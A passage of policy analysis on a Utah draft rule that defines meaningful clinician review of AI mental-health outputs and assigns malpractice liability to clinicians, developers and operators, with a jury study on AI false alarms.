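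For a review to be meaningful, a licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with the power to change or reject it. The draft lists five arrangements that do not qualify:

- checking a sample of outputs
- checking an output after the patient has received it
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
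- giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge them

The last exclusion is the most original. It reflects the fact that a person who approves hundreds of messages an hour is not really reviewing them, which fits the evidence on how people miss rare problems. But it will be hard to enforce, because the draft doesn't specify a number of outputs or minutes.

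By this definition, hardly any of the oversight of AI counselling so far was meaningful. Staff read Therabot's replies after users had received them, and Grow Therapy's clinicians read a selection. Most supervision of human trainees would not meet it either, since a supervisor hears about sessions days later and samples a few recordings. The draft would keep systems with these weaker forms of review under the state's agreements rather than ban them. That seems reasonable for a new technology if the state has enough staff to oversee the agreements. It is less clear whether Utah would treat an encouraging reply to a lonely user as a clinical action.

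The Utah office has said it wants responsibility to fall "where the real decision was made". Under the draft liability rules, a clinician who relies on an AI system's mistaken output is presumed to have met the standard of care, unless the system showed something that could reasonably have alerted her to the mistake. A patient can overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have noticed the mistake. The presumption does not protect the hospital or the developer.

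When a system acts before any clinician has reviewed its output, whoever controls it can be sued for malpractice as if they were a health care provider. This includes the developer and anyone with the "authority or practical ability" to configure, constrain or disable the system. An injured patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, and so would not have to work out whether the model or the clinic's settings caused the harm.

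Taken literally, the rule might also cover a therapist who can switch off a client's AI coach, as therapists at Grow Therapy can. She might then prefer not to have that ability, which would make her client less safe. Legislators could avoid this by limiting a clinician's liability to the decisions she made or neglected to make.

Juries would decide what a reasonable reviewer should have noticed, and an AI warning seems to influence them. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults considered a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI involved, 56.3% sided with the patient. The share was 72.9% when an AI system had flagged the bleed, but only 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the system's flags were false alarms.

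In the worked example of screening, 111 of every 112 flags were false. A reviewer who dismissed the one correct flag would look careless to a jury that saw only that conversation. A service should therefore record its false-alarm rate and the reviewer's reasons at the time. Those records would help a court judge the reviewer fairly and would show whether managers had overruled a recommendation to act.
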